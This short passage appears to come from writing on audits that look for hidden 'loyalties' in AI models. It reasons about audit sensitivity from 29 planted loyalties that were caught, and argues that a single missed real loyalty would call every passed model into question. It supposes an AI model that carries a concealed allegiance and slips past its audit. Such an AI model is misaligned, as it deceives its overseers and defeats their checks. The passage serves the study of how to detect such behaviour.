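If investigators later find a loyalty that the audit missed, every other model that passed the same audit needs another look. Counting the miss alongside the 29 planted loyalties it caught would reduce the lower 95% confidence bound on the audit's sensitivity only from 90% to 85%. That adjustment is probably far too small, because the missed loyalty would be the only real one in the sample.
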